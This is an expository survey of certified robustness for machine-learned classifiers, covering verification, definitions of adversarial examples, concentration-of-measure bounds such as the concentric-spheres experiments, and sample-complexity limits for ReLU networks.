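# Certifying the local robustness of learned classifiers near their training data

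## What a local robustness certificate says

A local robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learned classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a particular input. Researchers began looking for such proofs after two groups independently found, in 2013 and 2014, that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input make neural networks err, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). On images, the changes can be too small for a person to see. Researchers proposed defences, but stronger attacks defeated many of them. Unlike these defences, a proof covers every change up to a given size, including changes that nobody has tried. Hein and Andriushchenko's *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017), an early work of this type, adds that the guarantee holds whether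 the change comes from an attacker, noise or a failing sensor.

It is natural to seek robustness proofs near training examples, because people have labelled those examples with the right answers. Such a proof shows that the classifier's answer stays the same near an example, but not that it stays correct.

### Classifiers, images and distances

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. A training procedure starts from n examples that people have labelled and adjusts the classifier's parameters until it labels most of those examples correctly. Most classifiers compute a score for every label, and the answer f(x) is the label with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, meaning two labels tie for the highest score.

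A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of photographs in ten classes, have this format. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software commonly rescales to between 0 and 1.

Most work measures the size of a change by the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. In 3,072 dimensions the two can differ greatly. Raising every value in the image by one storage step gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255, about 0.004, but an ℓ2 distance of √3072/255, about 0.22. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 in both. A certified radius of 0.2 is therefore modest in ℓ2 but very large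 in ℓ∞.

Neither distance matches what a viewer would call a small change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that certificates in these distances are unlikely to cover rotating the picture or shifting it sideways, although either change may leave its content intact.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

A classifier f is locally robust at x with radius ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within distance ε of x. This holds for ε up to the distance from x to the decision boundary, where the nearest change in classification occurs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) calls this distance the "minimum adversarial distortion" and treats a certificate as a guaranteed lower bound on it. If the certified radius is 0.1, the boundary could therefore be at a distance of 0.11 or 5.

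Brau and colleagues distinguish certification, which finds a radius around x within which the classifier's answer is constant, from verification, which checks whether the answer is constant within a radius ε fixed in advance. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) write verification as an optimisation problem. For each rival label, the problem is to find the smallest gap, over all inputs in the ball of radius ε around x, between the score of the label assigned to x and the rival's score. If this smallest gap is positive for every rival, no input in the ball can change the answer.

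A complete verifier solves the problem exactly, so if it does not confirm robustness, the ball contains an input that the classifier labels differently from x. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the smallest gap. A positive bound still proves robustness, but a negative one leaves it unclear whether the classifier is fragile at x or the bound is loose. Incomplete verifiers are still widely used because complete verification is NP-complete for common networks.

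Some certification methods draw random samples, so their certificates have a small, stated probability of being wrong (Li and colleagues give 99.9% as an example of the confidence level). Even a deterministic certificate is proved for exact real numbers, but the program that issues it uses rounded arithmetic. Brau and colleagues treat this as a practical problem because researchers have found exploitable errors in a published certifier.

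A classifier's robust accuracy at a fixed radius ε is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and at which it is robust with radius ε. Computing this share exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, so papers report certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certificate of at least ε. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) distinguishes the true robust accuracy from the accuracy that a particular verification method yields, and the difference between them measures how loose the method is. Attacks give an upper bound. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, an attack within ε changes its answer on 300 of these, and a verifier certifies 450 of the other 600. Its robust accuracy on the test set is then between 45% and 60%, with 150 images undecided.

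### A linear classifier

The distance to the decision boundary has a closed form for a linear classifier. With two classes, the classifier computes a score F(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights, and the sign of F(x) determines the answer. The boundary is the flat surface where F is zero. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality has size at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, the product of the two Euclidean lengths. A change must therefore have length at least |F(x)|/‖w‖₂ to bring the score to zero. The change −F(x)w/‖w‖₂², which points straight at the boundary, reaches it with exactly that length. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives this formula as the starting point of DeepFool, an attack that applies it repeatedly to a linear approximation of a network.

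With more than two classes, the inputs given a particular label form a region with flat faces, one for each label whose region borders it. *DeepFool* (2015) derives the distance from x to the nearest face. For each label k other than y, divide the score gap F_y(x) − F_k(x) by the length of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors. The distance is the smallest of these quotients.

So a linear classifier has a perfect certificate that takes only a few divisions to compute, but the certified radius can still be small. Suppose a two-class classifier has 3,072 weights, each +1/√3072 or −1/√3072, so that ‖w‖₂ = 1, and it gives an image a score of 1. The image's ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 1. Its ℓ∞ distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, √3072, which gives about 0.018. Changing every value by five storage steps, each in its unfavourable direction, is enough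 to flip the answer, as long as no value leaves its range.

Retraining a classifier may not make it more robust. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), if the average inputs of two classes lie close together, every linear classifier that makes few errors on those classes has its boundary close to typical inputs. We can certify the radius within which such a classifier is robust around any input, but for almost all inputs that radius is too small to be useful.

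A network can also be hard to fool yet come with no way to prove it. Brau and colleagues describe such a network, trained on heavily altered images. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for networks trained with strong empirical defences, such as training on attacked images. Complete verifiers can confirm high robustness on small networks of this type, but most incomplete verifiers cannot.

Brau and colleagues call the two properties "logically independent", which is right for models as a whole but needs qualification at a single input. A valid certificate of radius ε implies robustness at that radius. "Not certifiable" can only mean that present methods fail within a practical computing time, because a complete verifier with unlimited time would settle every case it can express.

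A large margin, or gap between a classifier's scores, is no substitute for a certificate, because it can vanish over a very short distance. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For ResNet-56, a standard image network, the margin was 10.2 at the image itself and fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is about a third of the distance from changing every value by one storage step. The other network is designed to limit how fast its scores can change, and its certified radius at the same image was about 0.24. One image is little evidence about the two networks in general.

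### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

Loosely, an adversarial example is a slightly changed input x′ on which the classifier f errs. Definitions differ on which answer counts as right at x′. Let c be the true labelling, which gives every input its right label but is known only at the training points. The error set consists of all inputs on which f and c disagree. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare with f(x′).

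| Definition | Their term | x′ is an adversarial example of x when |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prediction | prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
| Entry into the error set | error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) |
| Disagreement with the original label | corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) |

The three definitions coincide when the classifier is right at the original input, so that f(x) = c(x), and the change leaves the true label alone, so that c(x′) = c(x). All three then compare f(x′) with the same label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both conditions nearly always hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, so the choice of definition makes little difference in much experimental work. Experimenters also have a practical reason to avoid the error-set definition. *Statistically Robust Neural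 Network Classification* (2019) notes that the changed inputs usually have no labels, so one cannot measure how often they fall into the error set.

The choice of definition matters a lot in theoretical work. A perfect classifier has an empty error set, so it has no adversarial examples under the error-set definition. Its answer still changes at the border between two true classes, so inputs near that border are vulnerable under the other two definitions.

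Diochnos and colleagues also worked out a case in which the definitions give different distances. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of places in which they differ. The true rule labels a string positive when certain places all hold a 1, and the learned rule has the same form but may use the wrong places. Suppose the true rule requires 20 places to hold a 1 and the learned rule requires those 20 and 80 more. This can easily happen if the learning algorithm starts by requiring a 1 in every place and drops a place only when a positive example has a 0 there, because a random string is positive only about once in a million draws.

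The learned rule is then wrong on about one string in a million, but a typical string is only about ten flips from an error. It has a 0 in ten of the 20 places that determine the true answer. Setting these to 1 changes the true answer to yes while the learned rule still answers no, so the rule becomes wrong without its answer changing. By the formula in the paper, changing the rule's answer takes about 50 flips on average, so its robustness looks excellent by that measure despite the nearby errors.

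A certificate rules out adversarial examples only in the first sense, where the prediction changes. Ruling out the other kinds requires further facts about the true labelling.

### Stable answers and correct answers

A classifier is stable near an input if its answer does not change there, and correct if that answer also matches the true label. Cullen and colleagues use the extreme example of a classifier that always returns the same label, so every input receives a certificate but accuracy is poor. With ten equally common classes, it is right on 10% of inputs, and its certified robust accuracy is 10% at every radius. This figure is low only because it counts inputs whose answers are correct as well as certified. Checking correctness requires labels, which are not available when the classifier is in use.

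Cullen and colleagues stress that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. The certificate may then measure the distance back to the correct answer. When the classifier mislabels an input, a certificate proves that it gives the same wrong label throughout the ball. The certificate alone does not show whether the input is clean.

In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) measured how often wrong answers receive certificates. They certified the answers of four small networks on photographs of traffic signs without using the labels, then checked the answers against the labels. In their summary example, requiring a certificate with a modest radius reduced the correct answers from about 90% of the images to 80%, and the wrong ones from about 8% to 2%. This suggests that wrong answers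 tend to lie closer to the decision boundary, so a missing certificate is a useful warning. But roughly one in forty of the certified answers was still wrong, despite a valid proof of its stability. The radii were also tiny. For one network, about 75% of images were certified and correct and 1% were certified and wrong at an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.003, which is less than one step between stored pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

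Franco and colleagues also prove that for networks built from piecewise linear functions, as many standard ones are, certificates exist at inputs sufficiently far from the training distribution. An image that belongs to none of the classes can therefore receive a certificate too.

Brau and colleagues conclude that certifying correctness would require access to the truth at the moment of answering, and that no current method comes close. Near a training point some of that truth is available. Let xᵢ be a training input with the right label yᵢ, and suppose that

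- the classifier gives the training label: f(xᵢ) = yᵢ;
- a certificate shows that f is constant on the ball of radius ε around xᵢ;
- the true labelling c is constant on the same ball.

Under these conditions, f(x′) = f(xᵢ) = yᵢ = c(xᵢ) = c(x′) for every x′ in the ball, so the classifier is right throughout. All of the conditions are necessary. Running the classifier once on xᵢ shows whether it gives the training label, and the certificate establishes that its output is constant on the ball. Whether the true label c is also constant there is a fact about the world, which no analysis of the network's parameters can establish. If c changes within the ball while the other two conditions hold, the classifier must be wrong somewhere in it, because one answer cannot match two different labels. A larger certified radius is then worse than a smaller one that stops before the true label changes.

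Three questions remain about inputs close to the training data. Does the classifier make an error on any of them, even when it makes very few errors overall? If not, can anyone prove that for a network of realistic size? And does the true label stay constant throughout the region the proof covers?

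## Why a small set of errors can lie close to almost every input

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. In two or three dimensions, those errors can all sit in one corner, far from nearly every other input. In several hundred dimensions, under many common distributions, most of the remaining inputs lie close to the errors no matter how the errors are arranged. Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure, meaning that almost all of the probability lies close to any set of non-negligible probability.

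Concentration limits how large a certified radius can be. If an input is correctly classified and the true label is constant throughout the certified ball around it, the ball contains no errors. Its radius therefore cannot exceed the distance to the nearest error, whatever the certification method.

### Most of a sphere lies near any equator

The effect is easiest to see on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so if the point is chosen uniformly at random, each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. For large d, a single coordinate follows almost exactly a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d.

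If one coordinate direction is taken as the north pole, the equator is the set of points where that coordinate is zero. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.045, so about 95% of the sphere's area lies within a height of 0.09 above or below the equator. On an ordinary globe, the same band holds only about 9% of the area. The choice of pole was arbitrary, so most of the high-dimensional sphere's area lies near any equator. Two random points are therefore nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, which puts them about √2 apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that the median distance is exactly r√2 for a sphere of radius r.

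A cap is the part of a sphere on one side of a flat cut, such as everything north of some latitude. On a globe, a cap with 1% of the area reaches about 11 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions it reaches 84 degrees from the pole, only 6 degrees short of the equator, because so little of the area lies nearer the pole. The cap therefore ends beside the band around the equator that holds almost all the other points.

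The ε-expansion of a set is the set together with every point within distance ε of it. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, which goes back to the French mathematician Paul Lévy, a cap has the smallest ε-expansion of all sets with the same area, for every ε. Splitting that area into several patches, or stretching it into a thin strip, brings it close to more points.

A half-sphere is a cap that reaches the equator, and its expansion takes in nearly everything very quickly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the bound that it covers at least

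1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere, with distance measured along the surface. For d = 500, this gives about 95% at ε = 0.1 and 99.997% at ε = 0.2. By the isoperimetric inequality, every set that covers at least half the sphere expands at least as fast. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives the general pattern for distributions with such an inequality: the probability left outside the ε-expansion shrinks on the order of exp(−dε²).

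### From the error rate to the nearest error

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied this geometry to classifiers in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their inputs lie on a sphere, and a random input falls in the error set E with probability μ. They asked how far a random input is from E on average. The derivation has four steps.

1. Replace E by a cap of the same area. For every ε, the share of points within ε of the cap is no larger than the share within ε of E, so the swap cannot reduce the mean distance. An upper bound for the cap therefore holds for every error set with that error rate.
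2. Find where the cap begins. It consists of the points whose first coordinate exceeds some height, which we can write as a/√d. Since that coordinate is approximately normal with variance 1/d, the share of points above this height is 1 − Φ(a), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. Setting this share equal to μ gives a = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).
3. Measure the distance from one point. A point outside the cap with first coordinate x₁ has to raise that coordinate by a/√d − x₁. Near the equator, a short move towards the pole raises it by almost the full length of the move, so the distance is also about a/√d − x₁.
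4. Take the average. Since x₁ averages zero, the mean distance is about a/√d, that is, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d.

With d = 500 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, so the mean distance is at most about 0.10. Two random inputs are about 1.41 apart.

The approximation is accurate when errors are rare. At an error rate of 50% it gives zero, although the mean distance to a half-sphere is about 0.4/√d. The proof sketch by Gilmer and colleagues also includes an extra factor of √2, which changes only the constant. When they sampled a million points and measured their distances to actual caps, the results closely matched the formula without that factor.

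The formula gives these upper limits on the mean distance:

| Error rate | d = 500 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.086 | 0.012 |

The two larger dimensions are those of colour images with 32 by 32 and 224 by 224 pixels, but the table's figures are for inputs spread evenly over a unit sphere, and images are not distributed that way.

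Reducing the error rate raises the limit on the mean distance very slowly. To double the limit in 500 dimensions from 0.10 to 0.21, a classifier has to make about six thousand times fewer errors. A mean distance of 0.5 would require an error rate of around 10⁻³⁰, which no test set could confirm. A classifier with 1% errors on this sphere therefore cannot have correct certificates with a large radius at most inputs, even with a better verifier, because most inputs have real errors nearby.

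The isoperimetric inequality also limits how far errors can be, on average, from correctly classified inputs. At a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the mean distance from an error to the nearest correctly classified input is at most about 0.015, again with equality for a cap. So on this data, certificates for wrong answers must be small on average, even when certificates for right answers reach 0.10. Franco and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments were consistent with this.

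Gilmer and colleagues argue that if nearly every error lies close to a correctly classified input, then an error that an attacker constructs looks like any other error. They conclude that, on the sphere, no distinguishing feature can identify adversarial examples.

### Two concentric spheres

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so trained networks might do worse. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which they knew the true label of every input, first presented in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). The dataset consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. An input comes from either sphere with equal probability, and its label is the sphere it came from. A simple rule classifies every input correctly by checking whether its length exceeds 1.15. The separation, or smallest distance between inputs with different true labels, is 0.3.

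A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points without repeats, made no errors on 10 million fresh points from each sphere. This puts its error rate on each sphere below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence, but does not prove that the rate is zero.

The researchers nevertheless found errors as soon as they searched for them. Their attack starts at a random point and takes small steps that increase the network's loss, the penalty that training minimises. After each step it rescales the point back to its own sphere, so the true label never changes and the data distribution could have produced every point along the way. The adversarial examples it found therefore lie on the data distribution, although some researchers had suggested that such examples lie off it. Their mean distance from random points on the inner sphere was 0.18, while the closest pair among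 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

The network's errors lie closer to typical inputs than the theorem requires. If errors with a total probability of 3 in 10 million formed a cap, their mean distance from a random point would be about 0.22. The gap may be larger, because the network's true error rate may be lower, which would put the cap farther away, and the attack may have missed nearer errors.

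Two-dimensional slices through the input space show why random testing misses the errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's decision boundary is close to the ideal circle halfway between the spheres. In a slice that includes the direction of a worst-case error, the boundary is badly warped, and the network confidently assigns points more than 2 units from the centre to the inner sphere. In a slice spanned by two such directions, the network misclassifies the entire outer circle. These slices occupy so little of the sphere that none of 10 million random points fell in them.

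The attack found no errors in classifiers trained in 10 to 90 dimensions, but it found errors at a mean distance of about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and 0.18 in 500. A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is free of errors, so the results below 100 dimensions are only suggestive.

Gilmer and colleagues compared 60 networks with the theoretical limit on the mean distance to the nearest error. They used three architectures, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and five training-set sizes, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At various stages of training, they used a million samples to estimate the error rate and attacks on 100 points to estimate the mean distance. They had to leave out networks with fewer than about one error in a million samples, because error rates that low could not be measured. All the remaining networks stayed close to the limit. A few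 appeared slightly beyond it, which the researchers attributed to sampling noise and to attacks that missed the nearest error. Over this range of error rates, geometry explains most of the networks' fragility, because hardly any other arrangement of the errors would have put them farther from the inputs on average.

### A network that can be perfect

One of the three architectures is simple enough to check exactly. The quadratic network squares the output of each hidden unit and adds up the squares. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it computes

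α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

from the rotated coordinates z of the input, and answers "inner sphere" if the sum is below 1. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. If a coefficient is 1.1, for example, the point of the inner sphere on that axis gives a sum of 1.1 and lands on the wrong side.

With the same supply of 50 million fresh points, training put all 500 coefficients in the right range. The resulting network had no errors anywhere on the data and hence no adversarial examples there. With one million training points, the network again made no error on 20 million random samples, but most of its coefficients were wrong. (The paper gives two sets of figures, 325 wrong coefficients with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and 394 with 10⁻¹¹.)

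The network can be very accurate despite having many wrong coefficients because a random point's length is spread almost evenly over the 500 axes. The sum is then close to the average coefficient, which is correct. An attacker can shift some of the length onto axes whose coefficients are too large, or too small, until the sum crosses 1. For the same reason, a classifier can ignore much of its input and still be accurate. By one of the paper's estimates, a rule that uses only 38% of the coordinates in 2,000 dimensions can reach an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

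Training may even introduce errors into a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network whose coefficients all started in the right range. The average loss on test data kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. This can happen because training lowers the average loss, which such rare errors barely affect.

A classifier that resists attack on this data is not necessarily hard to learn. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* describes a method that makes almost no errors on the two spheres, with or without an attack, after training on a modest number of points. The method uses the distances between points, which are close to 1.41 for pairs on the inner sphere and 1.84 for pairs on the outer one. Standard networks do not seem to find this solution. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes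 the spheres in the original experiment as under-sampled, and 50 million points are very few in 500 dimensions.

### The same argument in other spaces

The cap argument relies on an exact isoperimetric inequality, which is known for only a few spaces. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that a much weaker condition is enough. Their concentration function α(ε) describes how fast large sets expand. It is the largest probability that can remain outside the ε-expansion of a set with probability at least 1/2. In a concentrated space, α(ε) falls to nearly zero at a small ε.

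The theorem's proof has two stages. The first is to show that if the error rate μ is greater than α(ε₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within ε₁ of an error. Suppose instead that a set S, containing at least half of all inputs, lies farther than ε₁ from every error. By the definition of α, the ε₁-expansion of S has probability at least 1 − α(ε₁), which is greater than 1 − μ. The expansion must therefore contain an error, so some error lies within ε₁ of a point of S, which contradicts the choice of S.

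The inputs within ε₁ of an error therefore form a set with probability above 1/2, and the definition of α applies to this set too. Expanding it by a further ε₂ covers at least 1 − α(ε₂) of all inputs, so almost every input lies within ε₁ + ε₂ of an error.

For many spaces, including the sphere, α(ε) is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂dε²) for some constants k₁ and k₂. These are called normal Lévy families. Setting the bound equal to the error rate shows that ε₁ is of order √(ln(1/μ)/d), the same dependence on d as on the sphere. For d = 500 and μ = 1%, the half-sphere bound given earlier puts half of all inputs within 0.13 of an error and 99% within 0.26. The exact calculation with caps gives 0.10 and 0.21, so the general argument overestimates these distances only slightly.

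Mahloujifar and colleagues list further normal Lévy families, such as the normal distribution in d dimensions, the solid ball, the unit cube and the set of all orderings of a list. They also include every distribution whose d coordinates are independent, if distance is the number of coordinates that differ. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs with 3,072 independent values, the inequality they quote for this case implies that at least 99% of inputs can be turned into errors by changing at most 169 of their values, under 6%. The values may come from any distributions, but they must be independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

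The theorem also shows that if the error rate shrinks more slowly than exponentially in d, the distance from most inputs to the nearest error, relative to the typical distance between inputs, still tends to zero as d grows. Only an error rate that is exponentially small in d, or zero, can prevent this.

### Perfect classifiers on the unit cube

The proof does not depend on E being a set of errors, and Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that any undesirable set of inputs can replace it. If E is instead the set of inputs to which the classifier gives some other label, the result concerns changes in the classifier's answer, and even a perfect classifier changes its answer somewhere. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises results of this kind, which show that if one divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few parts,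 none of them negligible, most points lie close to a part other than their own.

Shafahi and colleagues worked this out for the unit cube, which is the natural home of images because every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Each class has its own probability density on the cube, and U is the highest value that the density of a given class reaches. The classifier may be of any kind, but it must give every point of the cube a label. The theorem covers any class whose label the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, a condition that at most one class can fail. Draw a random input from such a class. With probability at least

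1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

the classifier either mislabels it or gives a different answer at some point within ℓ2 distance ε. (The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues traced this to a typo, and the original proof does lead to π.)

The proof transfers a known result for the normal distribution to the cube. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a vector of d independent standard normal variables gives a uniformly random point of the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Under the normal distribution, half-spaces expand most slowly among sets of equal probability, and a half-space with probability 1/2 grows to probability Φ(t) when expanded by t. A set that fills half the cube therefore grows to fill at least Φ(√(2π) · ε) of it when expanded by ε.

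Now let that set be all the points that the classifier gives some other label. The points outside its expansion are safe, meaning that the classifier labels them correctly and gives the same label to every point within ε of them. Their volume is at most 1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε), which is less than exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The class density never exceeds U, so the probability of drawing a safe point is at most U times this volume.

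For U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is about 99.3%. A distance of 1 is small in a cube of 3,072 dimensions, where opposite corners are √3072, or about 55, apart and two uniformly random points are on average about √(3072/6), or 23, apart. A change of length 1, spread evenly over all the values, moves each by 0.018, or between four and five storage steps. The bound does not contain d, but typical distances grow like √d, so the same change becomes relatively smaller as the dimension grows.

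The choice U = 1 is an idealisation. A density on a cube of volume 1 can stay at or below 1 only if it is uniform over the cube, and if every class were uniform, no classifier could tell them apart. A class that fills at most half the cube has U of at least 2, which lowers the guarantee to 98.6% or less. With ten classes that each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10 and the guarantee is 93%. These guarantees are still strong, and they apply to every possible classifier, including perfect ones.

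Shafahi and colleagues also prove that the classifier's answer changes within ε of some inputs in a class if the class occupies at least ½ · exp(−πε²) of the cube's volume. This condition is very weak, since the required share is about 10⁻¹³⁷ at ε = 10. However, the result guarantees only that at least one input in the class is vulnerable.

### What the argument needs

All these results share one argument, which rests on three premises:

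- There is a target set of non-negligible probability or volume. For Gilmer and for Mahloujifar and their colleagues this is the error set, and for Shafahi and colleagues it is the part of the cube with other labels.
- The inputs are spread out. The neighbourhood of any such target set then quickly takes in almost all the probability.
- The radius at which this happens is small in the distance that one cares about.

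If all of these hold, most inputs lie within a small distance of the target set.

The theorem concerns distance to the error set, so it does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors. Such a classifier exists for the concentric spheres, and training found one for the quadratic network. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the only way to increase robustness significantly on this task is to reduce the error rate. The theorem therefore describes a limit on imperfectly trained classifiers and does not prove that the task is impossible.

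The cube theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, whose answer changes near x only where the true label changes too. The bound then shows that most inputs lie within ε of a point with a different true label, and a certificate of radius ε at such an input would have to cover that point. In practice, much of the cube belongs to no class, since most of its points look like random noise. A classifier could refuse to label these points, and Shafahi and colleagues accept that this would avoid the theorem, but an attacker could still push an input into the region where the classifier refuses to answer.

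The theorem's guarantee can depend entirely on how spread out the inputs are. Suppose that a class evenly fills a cube whose sides are half as long as those of the unit cube. In 3,072 dimensions its density is then 2³⁰⁷², and the bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 26. Two random members of that class are only about 11 apart, so halving the range of every value, a mild restriction, removes the guarantee for changes of any interesting size. Whether photographs are confined in this way is an empirical question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself.

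The guarantee also depends heavily on the choice of distance. The cube theorem holds for the ℓ∞ distance with the same formula, but ℓ∞ changes are interesting only when ε is well below 1. At ε = 8/255 with U = 2, the formula gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues report that some sets in the cube expand about as slowly in ℓ∞ as their bound allows, so a cleverer proof of the same kind would not help much. Their result is much stronger for changes to a few values. With U = 2, changing at most 150 of 3,072 values is enough to reach an error from more than 99% of a class.

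None of these theorems gives a way to find the nearby error, and finding the nearest one is computationally hard in general. This difficulty may protect a system from attackers in practice, but it doesn't help certify that the system is robust.

Finally, the theorems concern most inputs, and the training points may be among the exceptions. In the earlier example of a sphere in 500 dimensions with an error set of 1%, suppose we correct every error within 0.5 of any of 50 million training points. The balls of radius 0.5 around these points together cover less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the sphere, so the error rate remains 1% for any practical purpose. Every training point is now at least 0.5 from the nearest error, but a new random input is still about 0.10 from one on average. Concentration of measure therefore does not rule out large, correct certificates at every training point, but on data like this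 they would give almost no information about the surroundings of a new input.

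## Why training samples alone cannot bound the error between them

A training set gives the right answer only at its n points. For neural networks, concluding from these answers that the learned function is nearly right at every input in between can require an impossibly large n, because the true function may have a narrow spike that every training point misses. This argument does not use concentration of measure or assume an error rate, and it applies to every learning method, regardless of computing time.

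### Average error and uniform error

The average error of a learned function is the mean distance between its output and the true value over random inputs. Its uniform error is the largest such distance over all inputs. A test set estimates only the average error. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy is Intractable*, illustrate the difference with the one-variable function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). They trained a 22-layer network on the function's values at 1,000 random points, which lay about 0.001 apart on average. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its uniform error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large.

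Large errors can be too rare to affect the average or to show up in random tests, as the errors on the concentric spheres were. A thousand samples on a short line leave little room between them for large errors, but in high dimension almost all of the space is far from every sample.

### Hiding a bump from every sample

Berner and colleagues consider a learner that knows the true function u is a network of a certain size and receives the exact values of u at n points of the unit cube. They show that many different networks fit these values.

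The argument uses a bump, a function that is zero outside a small cube and peaks at the cube's centre. Networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t, can produce one exactly. Two such units make a tent-shaped function of one coordinate, with height 1 and half-width 1/M. Adding the tents for all d coordinates, subtracting d − 1 and applying another ReLU gives a bump in d dimensions. The result is positive only where every tent is positive, which is inside a cube of side 2/M. Limiting the network's weights also limits the bump's height, which can reach λ/(Md), where λ depends on the weight limit and the depth.

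We can divide the unit cube into (M/2)^d cells of side 2/M and place a bump in each. The n samples fall into at most n cells, so if there are at least 2n cells, at least half of the bumps contain no sample.

Suppose the true function is either one of these missed bumps or the same bump turned upside down. The learner receives n zeros in both cases, so it must return the same function. At the peak, the two possible true functions differ by twice the bump's height, so whatever value the returned function takes there, its error is at least the bump's full height for one of them.

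If d = 15 and M = 20, there are 10¹⁵ cells, and a trillion samples leave at least 99.9% of them empty. A bump in one empty cell covers 10⁻¹⁵ of the cube, so a million random test inputs would almost certainly miss it too.

*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) gives a shorter proof that uses a single bump with random position and sign. It only requires showing that a random point is usually far from every sample. The points within ℓ∞ distance r of any of the n samples have total volume at most n(2r)^d. For 50,000 samples in 3,072 dimensions, this is less than 10⁻²² even at r = 0.49, so nearly every point of the cube differs from each sample by more than 0.49 in at least one coordinate.

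### How many samples a uniform guarantee needs

The theorem of Berner and colleagues covers any set of target functions that includes all ReLU networks with d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d and limited weights, where L is at least 3. The limit is a number c that bounds the ℓq norm of each layer's weights, which is the q-th root of the sum of their absolute values raised to the power q. For q = ∞, this is simply the largest absolute weight. A method that guarantees a uniform error of at most η for every target needs at least

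n ≥ (Ω/(32d))^d · η^(−d)

samples, where

- Ω = c^L · d^(1−2/q) / (8 · 3^(2/q)) if q ≤ 2;
- Ω = c^L · (3d)^((L−1)(1−2/q)) / 48 if q ≥ 2.

Halving the error in this bound multiplies the number of samples by 2^d.

In the paper's example, c limits each weight and η is 1/1024. The bound then becomes n ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)). For d = 15, L = 7 and c = 2, this is about 10¹⁶⁰ samples. Standard results in learning theory show that the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with d if the learner just has to keep the average squared error small.

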